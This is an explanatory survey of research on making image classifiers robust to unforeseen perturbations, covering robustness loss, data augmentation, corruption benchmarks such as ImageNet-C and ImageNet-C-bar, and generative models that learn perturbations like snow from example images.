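# Learning robustness to unforeseen perturbations from out-of-distribution data

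## Perturbations, shifted data and what counts as unforeseen

A machine learning model is robust if its answers stay correct when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, should recognize a mug in dim light, in a blurred photograph, or from above. Engineers usually make a model robust to a change by including that change in its training. This works for blur because a few lines of code can blur any photograph. Research on unforeseen perturbations deals with changes for which no such code exists and the training set has no examples.

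Viewpoint is the standard case. Suppose a classifier has learned from still photographs, one per object, and must then recognise the objects from directions that the photographs do not show. The camera's movement is easy to describe. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. The effect on the picture is harder to work out because it depends on the object's three-dimensional shape, and a photograph of the front of a chair does not show the back. Rotating or stretching the flat image is therefore a poor substitute for photographing the chair from another side.

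Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how much unusual poses reduce recognition accuracy. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in odd rotations, and had people and networks choose between two names for each picture. Four of the five image-only networks scored 100% on the upright objects. On the rotated objects, the best of the five scored 70.1%, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited time and 50% for guessing. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another network had failed on them, which biases the comparison somewhat against the networks, but the best network still scored only 82% on the rest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles text as well as images, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, so not every model in 2024 had this weakness. Some models still had it at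 the end of 2025. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that two recent vision models, SigLIP2 and TIPS, degraded substantially at extreme viewpoints, while DINOv3 and CLIP degraded less.

### Terms

A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Whether a change qualifies depends on the task. Turning a photograph of a mug upside down is a perturbation because the photograph still shows a mug, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down is not, because it becomes a 9. The notation τ_t(x) means the input x after a perturbation τ with setting t, such as a rotation by t degrees.

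Some changes are borderline cases under this definition. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish unusual views from "accidental" ones, in which the camera lines up with an object in a way that hides its shape. A painting seen edge-on is still a painting, but the picture no longer contains the evidence. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, had the right category among its first five guesses for 68.7% of ordinary views, 42.6% of unusual ones and 3.0% of accidental ones. Better training might close the gap between ordinary and unusual views, but it can do little when the picture doesn't show the object's shape.

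The target data P are the data on which the model must work, such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cars and birds. The source data Q are other data in which the perturbation can be observed, such as short videos filmed while walking around household objects. Two frames of one video form a transformed pair, which consists of an example u and its perturbed version τ_t(u). The source and target data need not have any classes in common.

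Work on unforeseen perturbations often uses "out-of-distribution" in an unusual sense, to describe source data that differ from the target data and are used for training. The designer has plenty of target images and lacks only perturbed versions of them. The survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead applies the term to test data that follow a different distribution from the training data, when the test distribution is unknown during training. If the designer has a sample of the test data, even without labels, the problem becomes domain adaptation.

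A model f is invariant to a perturbation if it gives the same output before and after, f(τ_t(x)) = f(x). The mug classifier should be invariant to viewpoint. Equivariance applies to maps whose output can also be perturbed, such as maps from images to images. A map φ is equivariant if applying it before or after the perturbation gives the same result, φ(τ_t(u)) = τ_t(φ(u)). Converting a photograph to greyscale is equivariant to rotation, because the picture is the same whichever comes first. Painting a strip of blue sky along the top edge is not equivariant to rotation, because the strip's final position depends on the order. Zhu, An and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Unforeseen Robustness from Out-of-distribution Data Using Equivariant Domain Translator*, need an equivariant network that makes source images look like target data while keeping the perturbation intact.

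### The robustness loss

A single number expresses how far a model is from invariance on the target data:

L(f; P) = E[ ℓ( f(x), f(τ_t(x)) ) ]

L is the average difference between the model's output on an input x and its output on the perturbed version, taken over many random draws of x from P and of a setting t. The function ℓ measures this difference. In the simplest case, ℓ is 0 when the two outputs name the same class and 1 otherwise, so L is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so L can also be computed on unlabelled images or on images whose classes are unrelated to the task.

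A low robustness loss on its own is worth little, since a classifier that answers "cat" to everything scores a perfect zero. It becomes useful together with a low ordinary error rate. For a perturbed input to receive a wrong label, either the model was already wrong about the original or its answer changed between the two. With y for the correct label, which by definition is the same for both versions, this gives

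Pr[ f(τ_t(x)) ≠ y ] ≤ Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ] + L(f; P)

A classifier that is wrong on 5% of the original inputs and changes its answer on 3% of them when they are perturbed is wrong on at most 8% of the perturbed inputs. The true figure may be lower, because some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. The same step works for any ℓ that obeys the triangle inequality (the difference between two outputs is never larger than the sum of their differences from a third). Of the two terms on the right, the ordinary error rate is easy to measure from labelled target data, but measuring the robustness loss requires perturbed target images, which the designer lacks when the perturbation is unforeseen.

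The formula averages over random perturbations, but an attacker would pick the worst one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding result for that case. It splits the error under attack exactly into the natural error, which is the error on unchanged inputs, and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across.

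Zhang and colleagues also use a toy example to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are points on a line, and the true class alternates from one short stretch to the next. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker who may move each point by the length of one stretch can make it fail every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without the attack. The conflict arises only because the attacker may move a point into a stretch where the true class is different. Such a move is not a perturbation in the sense used here, so the example allows too wide a set of changes.

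### Training for a perturbation one can name

Data augmentation adds perturbed copies of the training examples, with their labels, to the training set. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) calls an augmentation valid if every copy shares the true label of its original, which is the condition in the definition of a perturbation. The paper augments images with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image-processing operations, and augments text by translating sentences into another language and back. *Equivariant Transformer Networks* (Tai, Bailis and Valiant, 2019) notes that augmentation does not guarantee invariance on data outside the training set. According to *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026), networks with the transformation built into their architecture do offer guarantees, but for a group of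 transformations that the designer has chosen, such as all rotations.

Consistency regularisation penalises a model for giving different outputs to the two members of a transformed pair. The training objective adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual penalty for wrong labels. Since the consistency penalty needs no labels, it can be applied to many unlabelled images. At each training step, Xie and colleagues hold the output on the original fixed and move the output on the perturbed copy towards it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their method raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78% with labels for only a tenth of the training set. They explain the method by treating images as points, linked whenever the perturbation can turn one into the other. In this account, a label spreads from one point to every point linked to it, directly or through a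 chain, so a perturbation that links more images of a class reduces the number of labels needed. Xie and colleagues made their pairs with code, but the penalty doesn't require this. Two frames of a video would also work, so the technique can be used for perturbations that nobody can write as code.

Adversarial training swaps random perturbations for the most damaging ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

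min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L here is the ordinary classification loss, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may add to the input. In their experiments S allows every pixel value to shift by at most a small fixed amount, a set known as an ℓ∞ ball. The inner search starts somewhere in S, steps repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves S. The outer step then updates the model on the images that the search found. Their CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 46% under the strongest attacks they tried. Driving this loss to nearly zero would guarantee that almost no change inside S fools the model, but the guarantee stops at the edge of S, and the designer draws that edge before training begins. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, adds to the ordinary loss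 a comparison of the output on the attacked image with the output on the original. It is in effect consistency regularisation against the worst perturbation in the set.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two test sets that many of the later experiments use. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

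Papers often report the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, the model's error is summed over five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified 23.9% of clean images and had an mCE of 76.7, which means that its error on corrupted images averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's.

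Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, though they allow other distortions and ordinary augmentation such as cropping. Under that rule the corruptions are held-out perturbations: the code is public, and training leaves it out on purpose so that the test means something. (Models trained on images from the whole web may have met similar corruptions anyway.)

### Four levels of ignorance

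Which training methods are open to a designer depends on what the designer has to hand.

1. There is a formula. Code can rotate a photograph or add noise to it, and so produce as many transformed pairs from the target data as anyone wants.
2. There is no formula, but the target data contain transformed pairs. A shop's catalogue may show every item from several sides.
3. Transformed pairs exist only in other data. The target data are single photographs, and the changes of viewpoint appear in videos of unrelated objects.
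4. There are no examples anywhere. An attack that somebody will invent next year belongs here.

At level 2, the pairs can sometimes substitute for the missing formula. Ruan and colleagues started from many views of each object and fitted a neural radiance field, a network that learns from such views to render the object from any direction. This let them search over the six camera numbers for the most damaging viewpoints and run adversarial training on them. The method required a purpose-built collection of 1,000 synthetic objects, and it does not help someone who has only one photograph per object.

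That person is at level 3, where the robustness loss that matters is an average over P, but every available pair comes from Q. A model's predictions may be consistent across video frames of chairs and shoes and still change when a small photograph of a truck is perturbed.

Level 4 is awkward to study because testing a perturbation requires an example of it. Researchers simulate it by holding some perturbations out of training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) devised four new attacks, including fog and snow optimised to mislead the classifier, and put them in a suite of six. They advised against adversarial training on any of the six when using the suite as a test. Their real-world example is online advertising, where advertisers alter the pixels of an advertisement to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of advertisements.

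Papers use "unforeseen" for both level 3 and level 4. Zhu and colleagues use it for a perturbation with no known characterisation and no training examples that reflect it. They then look for examples in out-of-distribution data, which puts their work at level 3. Kang and colleagues use it for an attack that the designer of the defence does not know and that leaves the true label unchanged, which is level 4.

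Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, complained that the term had no formal definition and supplied one, under which an adversary is unforeseen if the set of changes available to it at test time strictly contains the set used in training. This definition does not match the division into levels. A model trained against small pixel shifts faces an unforeseen adversary when it meets larger ones, even though the perturbation formula is the same and only its size setting has increased. The definition is also usefully strict. Dai and colleagues note that one well-known defence against "unforeseen" attacks had trained on a set of changes broad enough to contain a large part of the attacks in its own test.

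Evidence from level 3 does not settle level 4, or the reverse. If a classifier becomes robust to viewpoint changes using videos from another dataset, this shows that recorded examples can carry over from one kind of image to another, but it is not evidence about perturbations nobody has recorded. If a model trained against small pixel shifts is still vulnerable to adversarial fog, pairs of clear and foggy pictures from another dataset might still have made it robust.

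## Training on one kind of image distortion and testing on another

Image distortions are the easiest perturbations to hold out of training. Researchers can train a network on some distortions and test whether it is also robust to the others.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, reported early on that robustness to one kind of image distortion mostly doesn't carry over to others. They further trained existing networks on distorted images. The resulting networks did far better than the originals on distorted images, but poorly on kinds of distortion they hadn't been trained on. Dodge and Karam therefore trained an "expert" network for each kind, with a gating network that decides how much weight each expert gets on a given image. This approach suits a designer who can list the distortions in advance.

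### Two kinds of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known version of the experiment, comparing neural networks with people. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, so that nobody had to tell dog breeds apart. They then degraded the pictures in twelve ways: removing colour, swapping colours for their opposites, lowering contrast, blurring, keeping only fine detail, rotating by quarter turns, two manipulations of frequency components, three "eidolon" distortions that scramble the picture locally, and noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cuts visual processing short, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Three to six people took part in each experiment, for a total of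 82,880 trials.

Three standard networks trained on ordinary photographs roughly matched people on the colour changes and did worse than people on every other distortion. Under strong uniform noise, one of them labelled almost every picture "bottle". Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) note in a later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, that people were still right 50–60% of the time at a noise level where all three networks performed at chance.

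Geirhos and colleagues (2018) then trained new networks from scratch on distorted images, one network per distortion. They dropped the eidolon distortions, which were too slow to generate, and added salt-and-pepper noise. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. This result was new. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, had trained existing networks further on blurred or noisy pictures of ten dog breeds, and people still did much better. On the other distortions, the networks trained by Geirhos and colleagues were sometimes slightly better than a network trained on clean images and sometimes worse.

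The most striking failure was between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. A network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other, though the two sets of images look much alike to a person. Uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount within a fixed range, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white. Before adding either, the researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30%, so the two sets differed only in the noise.

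Training on more distortions barely improved accuracy on distortions left out of training. A single network trained on eight distortions at once reached high accuracy on all of them, but only 11–14% on the kind of noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved on a few distortions outside their training, but they also trained for twice as long, which may account for most of the gain.

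These results are partly out of date, because the 2018 networks were trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 retest of 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, in which networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness overall, although none came close on blur. Popular older networks trained only on ImageNet still fell clearly short. The retest leaves open whether the networks trained on more images had learned something general or whether their training data had included similar distortions. A later benchmark, LAION-C, addresses this question.

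### Measuring how close training is to the test

Some augmentations help with distortions they don't contain. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images made by overlaying several randomly altered copies of a picture, using one type of alteration per classifier, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations, such as sideways shifts, helped a lot, and colour alterations did not help at all. The shifts probably helped because overlaid shifted copies look like a blurred picture.

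To test this idea more widely, they needed a way to measure the distance between an augmentation and a corruption. They took a classifier trained with only the default augmentation and read off the activations in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x) for an image x. Any transformation t then has a position in this feature space, given by the average shift it causes:

f(t) = E[ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The average runs over a sample of images, 100 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

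MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

where A is a set of 100,000 transformations drawn at random from the scheme and c is a random draw of the corruption. In words, it is the distance from the average corruption to the single closest augmentation.

An experiment supports using the closest augmentation instead of the average one. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The distance between the average training augmentation and the average test corruption grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the error poorly. Networks seem to need only a few relevant examples, even when most of the training augmentations are irrelevant.

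They then took nine simple operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and trained with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly). The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. The paper suggests brightness varies so much from picture to picture that an average shift describes it badly.

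The correlation might be due to variety rather than closeness, because a subset with more operations produces more varied images. That variety makes one of them likely to land closer to any given corruption, but it might also help for some unrelated reason. A further experiment by Mintun and colleagues holds the number of transformations fixed. It uses AugMix, a popular method that applies random chains of simple operations to copies of an image and blends the results. They drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, ranked them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained on subsets of equal size. Training with only about 100 of the closest transformations already gave higher accuracy than ordinary AugMix, and the gain from choosing close ones reached about 1 percentage point. Choosing the farthest ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The number of transformations cannot explain that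 loss, though some of it may be due to severity, since the farthest transformations could also be the most severe.

This account could also explain why robustness to one noise did not transfer to the other in 2018. Transfer depends on how close two distortions are in a network's features, and two noises that look alike to a person may be far apart in those features. Nobody has shown this for the 2018 pair, which Mintun and colleagues did not measure.

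### Corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

If the benefit comes from closeness, a method may score well on ImageNet-C because its augmentations resemble those 15 corruptions. This could happen even when the exact test corruptions are left out of training, as is usual. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second test, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in feature space, and set the severities so that a network trained with default augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's scores. The ten corruptions include checkerboards that cover parts of the picture, sparkles, wave patterns and the distortion seen through rippling water. CIFAR-10-C̄ is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

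| Training augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Reduction on C (points) | Reduction on C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

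Every method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, matched AugMix on the original benchmark but lost nearly all of its advantage on the new set, as expected, since its augmentations resemble only the noise corruptions and a few others. Five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, did not show this pattern. Three of them made fewer errors on the new set, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

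The remaining gains also varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one wave pattern by 31 points and on "inverse sparkles" by only 2.3. If the average left out blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for default augmentation. An average over corruptions can therefore depend heavily on which ones the benchmark includes. Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruptions the way machine learning splits data, with one group for developing a method and a dissimilar group for the final test.

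### Does broad augmentation teach something general?

Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). A more hopeful view than Mintun's is that enough random variety teaches a network to ignore superficial changes in general, including changes unlike any it has seen. Both views predict that broad augmentation beats narrow augmentation, but on Mintun's closeness account, this is because using more kinds of transformation makes it more likely that one of them is similar to the test corruption. The views differ on corruptions that resemble none of the augmentations, where only the more hopeful one predicts that broad augmentation will help.

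AugMix gives the hopeful view some support. Its 8.9-point reduction in error shrank to 5.3 points on ImageNet-C̄, and would still have been about 3 points without blue noise and the checkerboard. On CIFAR-10-C̄, it cut the error from 27.1% to 16.0%. However, the new corruptions were chosen to be far from the old ones, not from AugMix's transformations, so some may well be close to those transformations. For many of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C̄, the distance to the training augmentations again predicted the error. AugMix's remaining advantage is therefore an upper limit on how much general robustness it provides, at least for these corruptions.

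**Flat minima.** Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a theory in which the kind of test corruption hardly matters. Training ends at parameter values where the loss is low. Such a minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They argue that small changes to an input have the same effect as small changes to the parameters, so augmentations that fill the neighbourhood of each image lead to flatter minima. From this they derive a bound of the form

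error on test data < loss on augmented training data + ½ Div(D, T) + a term that shrinks as the neighbourhood grows

Here D is the original data, T is the test data, and ½ Div(D, T) is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T assign to any one set of images.

The middle term limits what the theory can explain, because augmentation doesn't change it. For heavy distortion, the term is close to its maximum of 1, since a noisy photograph is easy to tell from a clean one. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing about performance under strong corruption. The theory may still be right that augmentation flattens minima.

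The paper's experiments fit the theory only loosely. Yoo and Yoon measured how often each method produces images very close to the original and expected more such images to bring more robustness. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, AugMix did so about 80 times as often as PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. Yet PixMix had the lower error on the corrupted images, 35.1% against 42.6%, with 59.1% for standard training. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced nearby images about equally often, but AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. (This was a single run with a small network, and Mintun's larger network gained far more from AugMix.)

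One of their results seems to depend more on how closely the training images resemble the test images. StyleAug repaints photographs in random artistic styles and almost never produces an image near the original. It increased errors on ImageNet-C but gave the largest improvement of the five methods on PACS, a test of recognising objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where it raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%. Resemblance explains this gain only partly at best, because StyleAug received extra tuning for this kind of test and lost 3.7 points on OfficeHome, another collection with several visual styles. None of the five methods gave useful protection against the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, small worst-case pixel changes that left the error above 99%.

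**Stylised synthetic images.** In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a roughly even mix of real and generated images. They repainted some of both kinds in the styles of 1,000 paintings and applied TrivialAugment, which picks simple image operations at random. For CIFAR-10 they also blanked out random rectangles and added patches of noise, avoiding the exact noise types in the tests. The network scored 97.01% on clean images and 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, a record when the paper appeared in December 2025. It scored 88.4% on the dissimilar distortions of CIFAR-10-C̄, about 5 points lower than on CIFAR-10-C. With standard training the gap was about 1 point (71.55% on CIFAR-10-C and 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C̄).

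Their shorter comparison runs show which ingredient helps where. Random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but by 7.9 on CIFAR-10-C̄, which includes a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. Adding noise to random erasing raised accuracy by a further 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, which has three kinds of noise among its 15 corruptions, and by 3.0 on CIFAR-10-C̄. This pattern is expected if training helps most on similar distortions. The generated and repainted images were not essential on CIFAR-10 either. TrivialAugment with erasing and noise reached 91.71% and 86.13% on the two sets, while TrivialAugment with stylised synthetic images reached 91.35% and 86.1%.

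The strongest evidence for a general benefit comes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The stylised synthetic method beat the combination of TrivialAugment, erasing and noise by 8.9 points on the familiar corruptions and 5.8 on the dissimilar ones, which were picked to be unlike the benchmark. But generated images on their own raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.4% on clean images and from 31.0% to 39.9% on the dissimilar corruptions, so much of the gain on the dissimilar set came with a better classifier overall. Adding the painting styles and TrivialAugment to the generated images brought another 15.8 points on the familiar corruptions and 4.8 on the dissimilar ones. Broad augmentation therefore does help on dissimilar corruptions, but in this case by less than a third as much as on familiar ones.

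### Closeness without a formula

Computing Mintun's distance requires samples of the perturbation, so a designer who has none cannot use it to choose augmentations. It does not require a formula for the perturbation, though. The position f(t) is an average difference between the features of two versions of the same image, so image pairs from the source data that differ by the perturbation would be enough to estimate it. Mintun and colleagues computed it only for corruptions they could write as code. Viewpoint would be a hard case because its effect differs from object to object, so an average shift may describe it as badly as it describes brightness.

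## Learning a perturbation from examples with a generative model

A designer can use examples of a perturbation to find augmentations that resemble it, and also to train a perturbation generator, a generative model that takes an image and returns a perturbed version. The generator makes augmentation, consistency regularisation and adversarial training possible without a formula for the perturbation. Snow is a typical case because it is easy to photograph, but it is hard to write a program that adds convincing snow to any street scene.

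Two papers developed this idea at about the same time. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) trained generators on two separate collections of images, one with the perturbation and one without. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) required pairs consisting of an image and its perturbed version. Such pairs are harder to collect, but they made it possible to measure how well the generator had captured the perturbation.

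### Learning from unmatched images

Robey and colleagues write the generator as G(x, δ), where x is an image and δ is a short list of numbers that controls the perturbation, like the setting t in τ_t(x). For a photograph of a street sign, one value of δ might add light snow and another a blizzard. The notation also covers perturbations defined by a formula, such as G(x, δ) = x + δ with δ small, which gives the pixel shifts that Mądry and colleagues used.

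Without a formula, the designer collects ordinary images (A) and images that show the perturbation (B). The two collections need not show the same scenes. Training looks for a G that makes images from A, with random values of δ, look statistically like images from B:

minimise over G the distance d( P_B , distribution of G(x, δ) )

where x comes at random from A and δ from a simple distribution. This condition is not enough on its own. A network that ignored x and produced a random snowy picture would satisfy it perfectly, but the picture would no longer match the label of x.

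The generator therefore has to keep the content of the image. Robey and colleagues used MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), an existing network that turns one kind of image into another. Its encoder splits an image into two codes, one for what the picture shows and one for incidental features such as weather or lighting, and its decoder rebuilds an image from the two codes. To perturb a picture, MUNIT keeps the first code, replaces the second with random numbers, δ, and decodes the result. During training, a further network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones in B, and the generator learns to produce images that this network classifies as real. This method uses no labels, but it also doesn't guarantee that the content survives. If the generator turns one street sign into another, the classifier will train on a wrong label.

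Once the generator is ready, the classifier's weights w solve

min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( G(x, δ), y; w ) ]

where Δ is the set of allowed settings and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. This is the adversarial training objective, except that the search runs over the generator's settings instead of over pixels. The search space is much smaller as a result. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 pixel values, but δ had only eight numbers.

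Finding the exact maximum is still impractical, so Robey and colleagues propose three approximations. Each also trains on the original images.

- Model-based robust training (MRT) tries k random draws of δ for each batch of images and trains on the draw with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts from one setting and takes k steps in the direction that raises the loss.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) makes k random draws and trains on all of them.

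The two random methods usually did better here than gradient search, although gradient search gives the strongest defences against small pixel changes. In a test on photographs of house numbers with changed brightness, MAT fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.6% with five, while MRT rose from 81.2% with one draw to 83.2% with twenty. Robey (2024) suggests in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that gradient search stays close to its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range of settings. A longer gradient search may also find settings where the generator produces poor images.

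### Heavier snow than the generator has seen

Images of light snow are easier to collect than images of a blizzard, so it would help if a generator trained on light snow could also prepare a classifier for blizzards. Robey and colleagues tested this on CURE-TSR, a collection of street-sign images that grades snow, haze, rain and other conditions from level 0 (none) to level 5. They trained the generator on unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, then trained the classifier with MRT on labelled level-0 images and tested it on levels 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained another classifier in the standard way on labelled images from both levels 0 and 2, which gave it level-2 labels that their own method did not have.

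At level 5, the classifier trained with the generator recognised 70.7% of the snowy signs, compared with 60.9% for standard training. At level 3, the difference was only 1.5 points (88.0% against 86.5%). Adversarial training against small pixel changes barely helped with heavy snow (61.8%) and lowered accuracy on signs that had lost their colour (64.9%, compared with 78.8% for standard training).

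Robey's thesis contains a fairer version of the test, in which the generator learned from levels 0 and 1 and every classifier trained on labelled images from the same two levels. The table shows accuracy at level 5 in both experiments, with ten draws for MRT.

| Condition | 2020 paper: standard training | 2020 paper: MRT | Thesis: standard training | Thesis: MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 70.7% | 52.8% | 68.4% |
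| Haze | 47.5% | 70.1% | 51.2% | 60.4% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 89.4% | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The advantage on snow and loss of colour remains in the fairer test. The advantage on haze shrinks from about 23 points to 9, and the one on rain nearly disappears. On both haze and rain, standard training did worse in the 2020 paper than in the thesis, even though it used heavier examples there. The two experiments must have differed in other ways, and the 2020 baselines for haze and rain were probably too weak.

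In the thesis, the generator helped only in severe conditions. At level 2, just above the training levels, MRT's effect ranged from a gain of 2.2 points on snow to a loss of 3.4 points on signs without colour.

The thesis results for snow suggest that random variety from the generator was enough for the method to handle blizzards, without a search for the heaviest snow the generator can make. MRT with a single draw, which involves no search, also scored 68.4% at level 5. MDA, which doesn't search either, scored 68.5%.

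Heavier snow counts as unforeseen under Dai and colleagues' definition, because the set of changes is larger at test time than in training. These experiments show that a learned perturbation can extend to more severe changes of the same kind, which is easier than extending to another kind of perturbation.

### New classes on ImageNet-C

In another test, Robey and colleagues trained each generator on ten ImageNet classes and their corrupted versions from ImageNet-C. They used that generator to train a classifier on 50 other classes, then tested the classifier on corrupted images of those 50. The generator's training data therefore included the corruption used in the test, but no corrupted images of the test classes.

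| Corruption | Standard training | AugMix | MDA with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

AugMix scored about 1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. These three runs most likely failed, since AugMix substantially reduced errors on ImageNet-C in the experiments of Mintun and colleagues, so the scores cannot be a fair measure of the method. AugMix did work on fog and frost, although it had seen neither corruption. It scored higher than the generator on fog and lower on frost.

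Compared with standard training, which is the better baseline, the generator raised accuracy by between 8.9 points (contrast) and 26.1 points (brightness). A perturbation learned on some classes can therefore help on others, which is also why researchers have tried generators for classes with few training images. This test required only modest transfer between classes, though, because all 60 classes are animals in ImageNet's usual numbering and the code that makes the corruptions works the same way on any picture.

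### Reusing a generator on another dataset

A designer at level 3 has examples of the perturbation only from other data, and so needs a generator that works on images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Robey and colleagues tested this with several pairs of datasets. For each pair, they trained a generator on the first dataset and used it to make perturbed versions of unperturbed images from the second. They then trained a classifier on both the unperturbed images and the generated versions, and tested it on real perturbed images from the second dataset.

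| Generator learned from | Classifier trained and tested on | Perturbation | Standard training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Japanese characters (K-MNIST) | Blue background to red | 47.9% | 89.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Blue background to red | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | Street signs (CURE-TSR) | Bright to dark | 47.6% | 73.0% |
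| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | Street signs (CURE-TSR) | Snow | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | Street signs (CURE-TSR) | Dark to bright | 41.5% | 46.6% |

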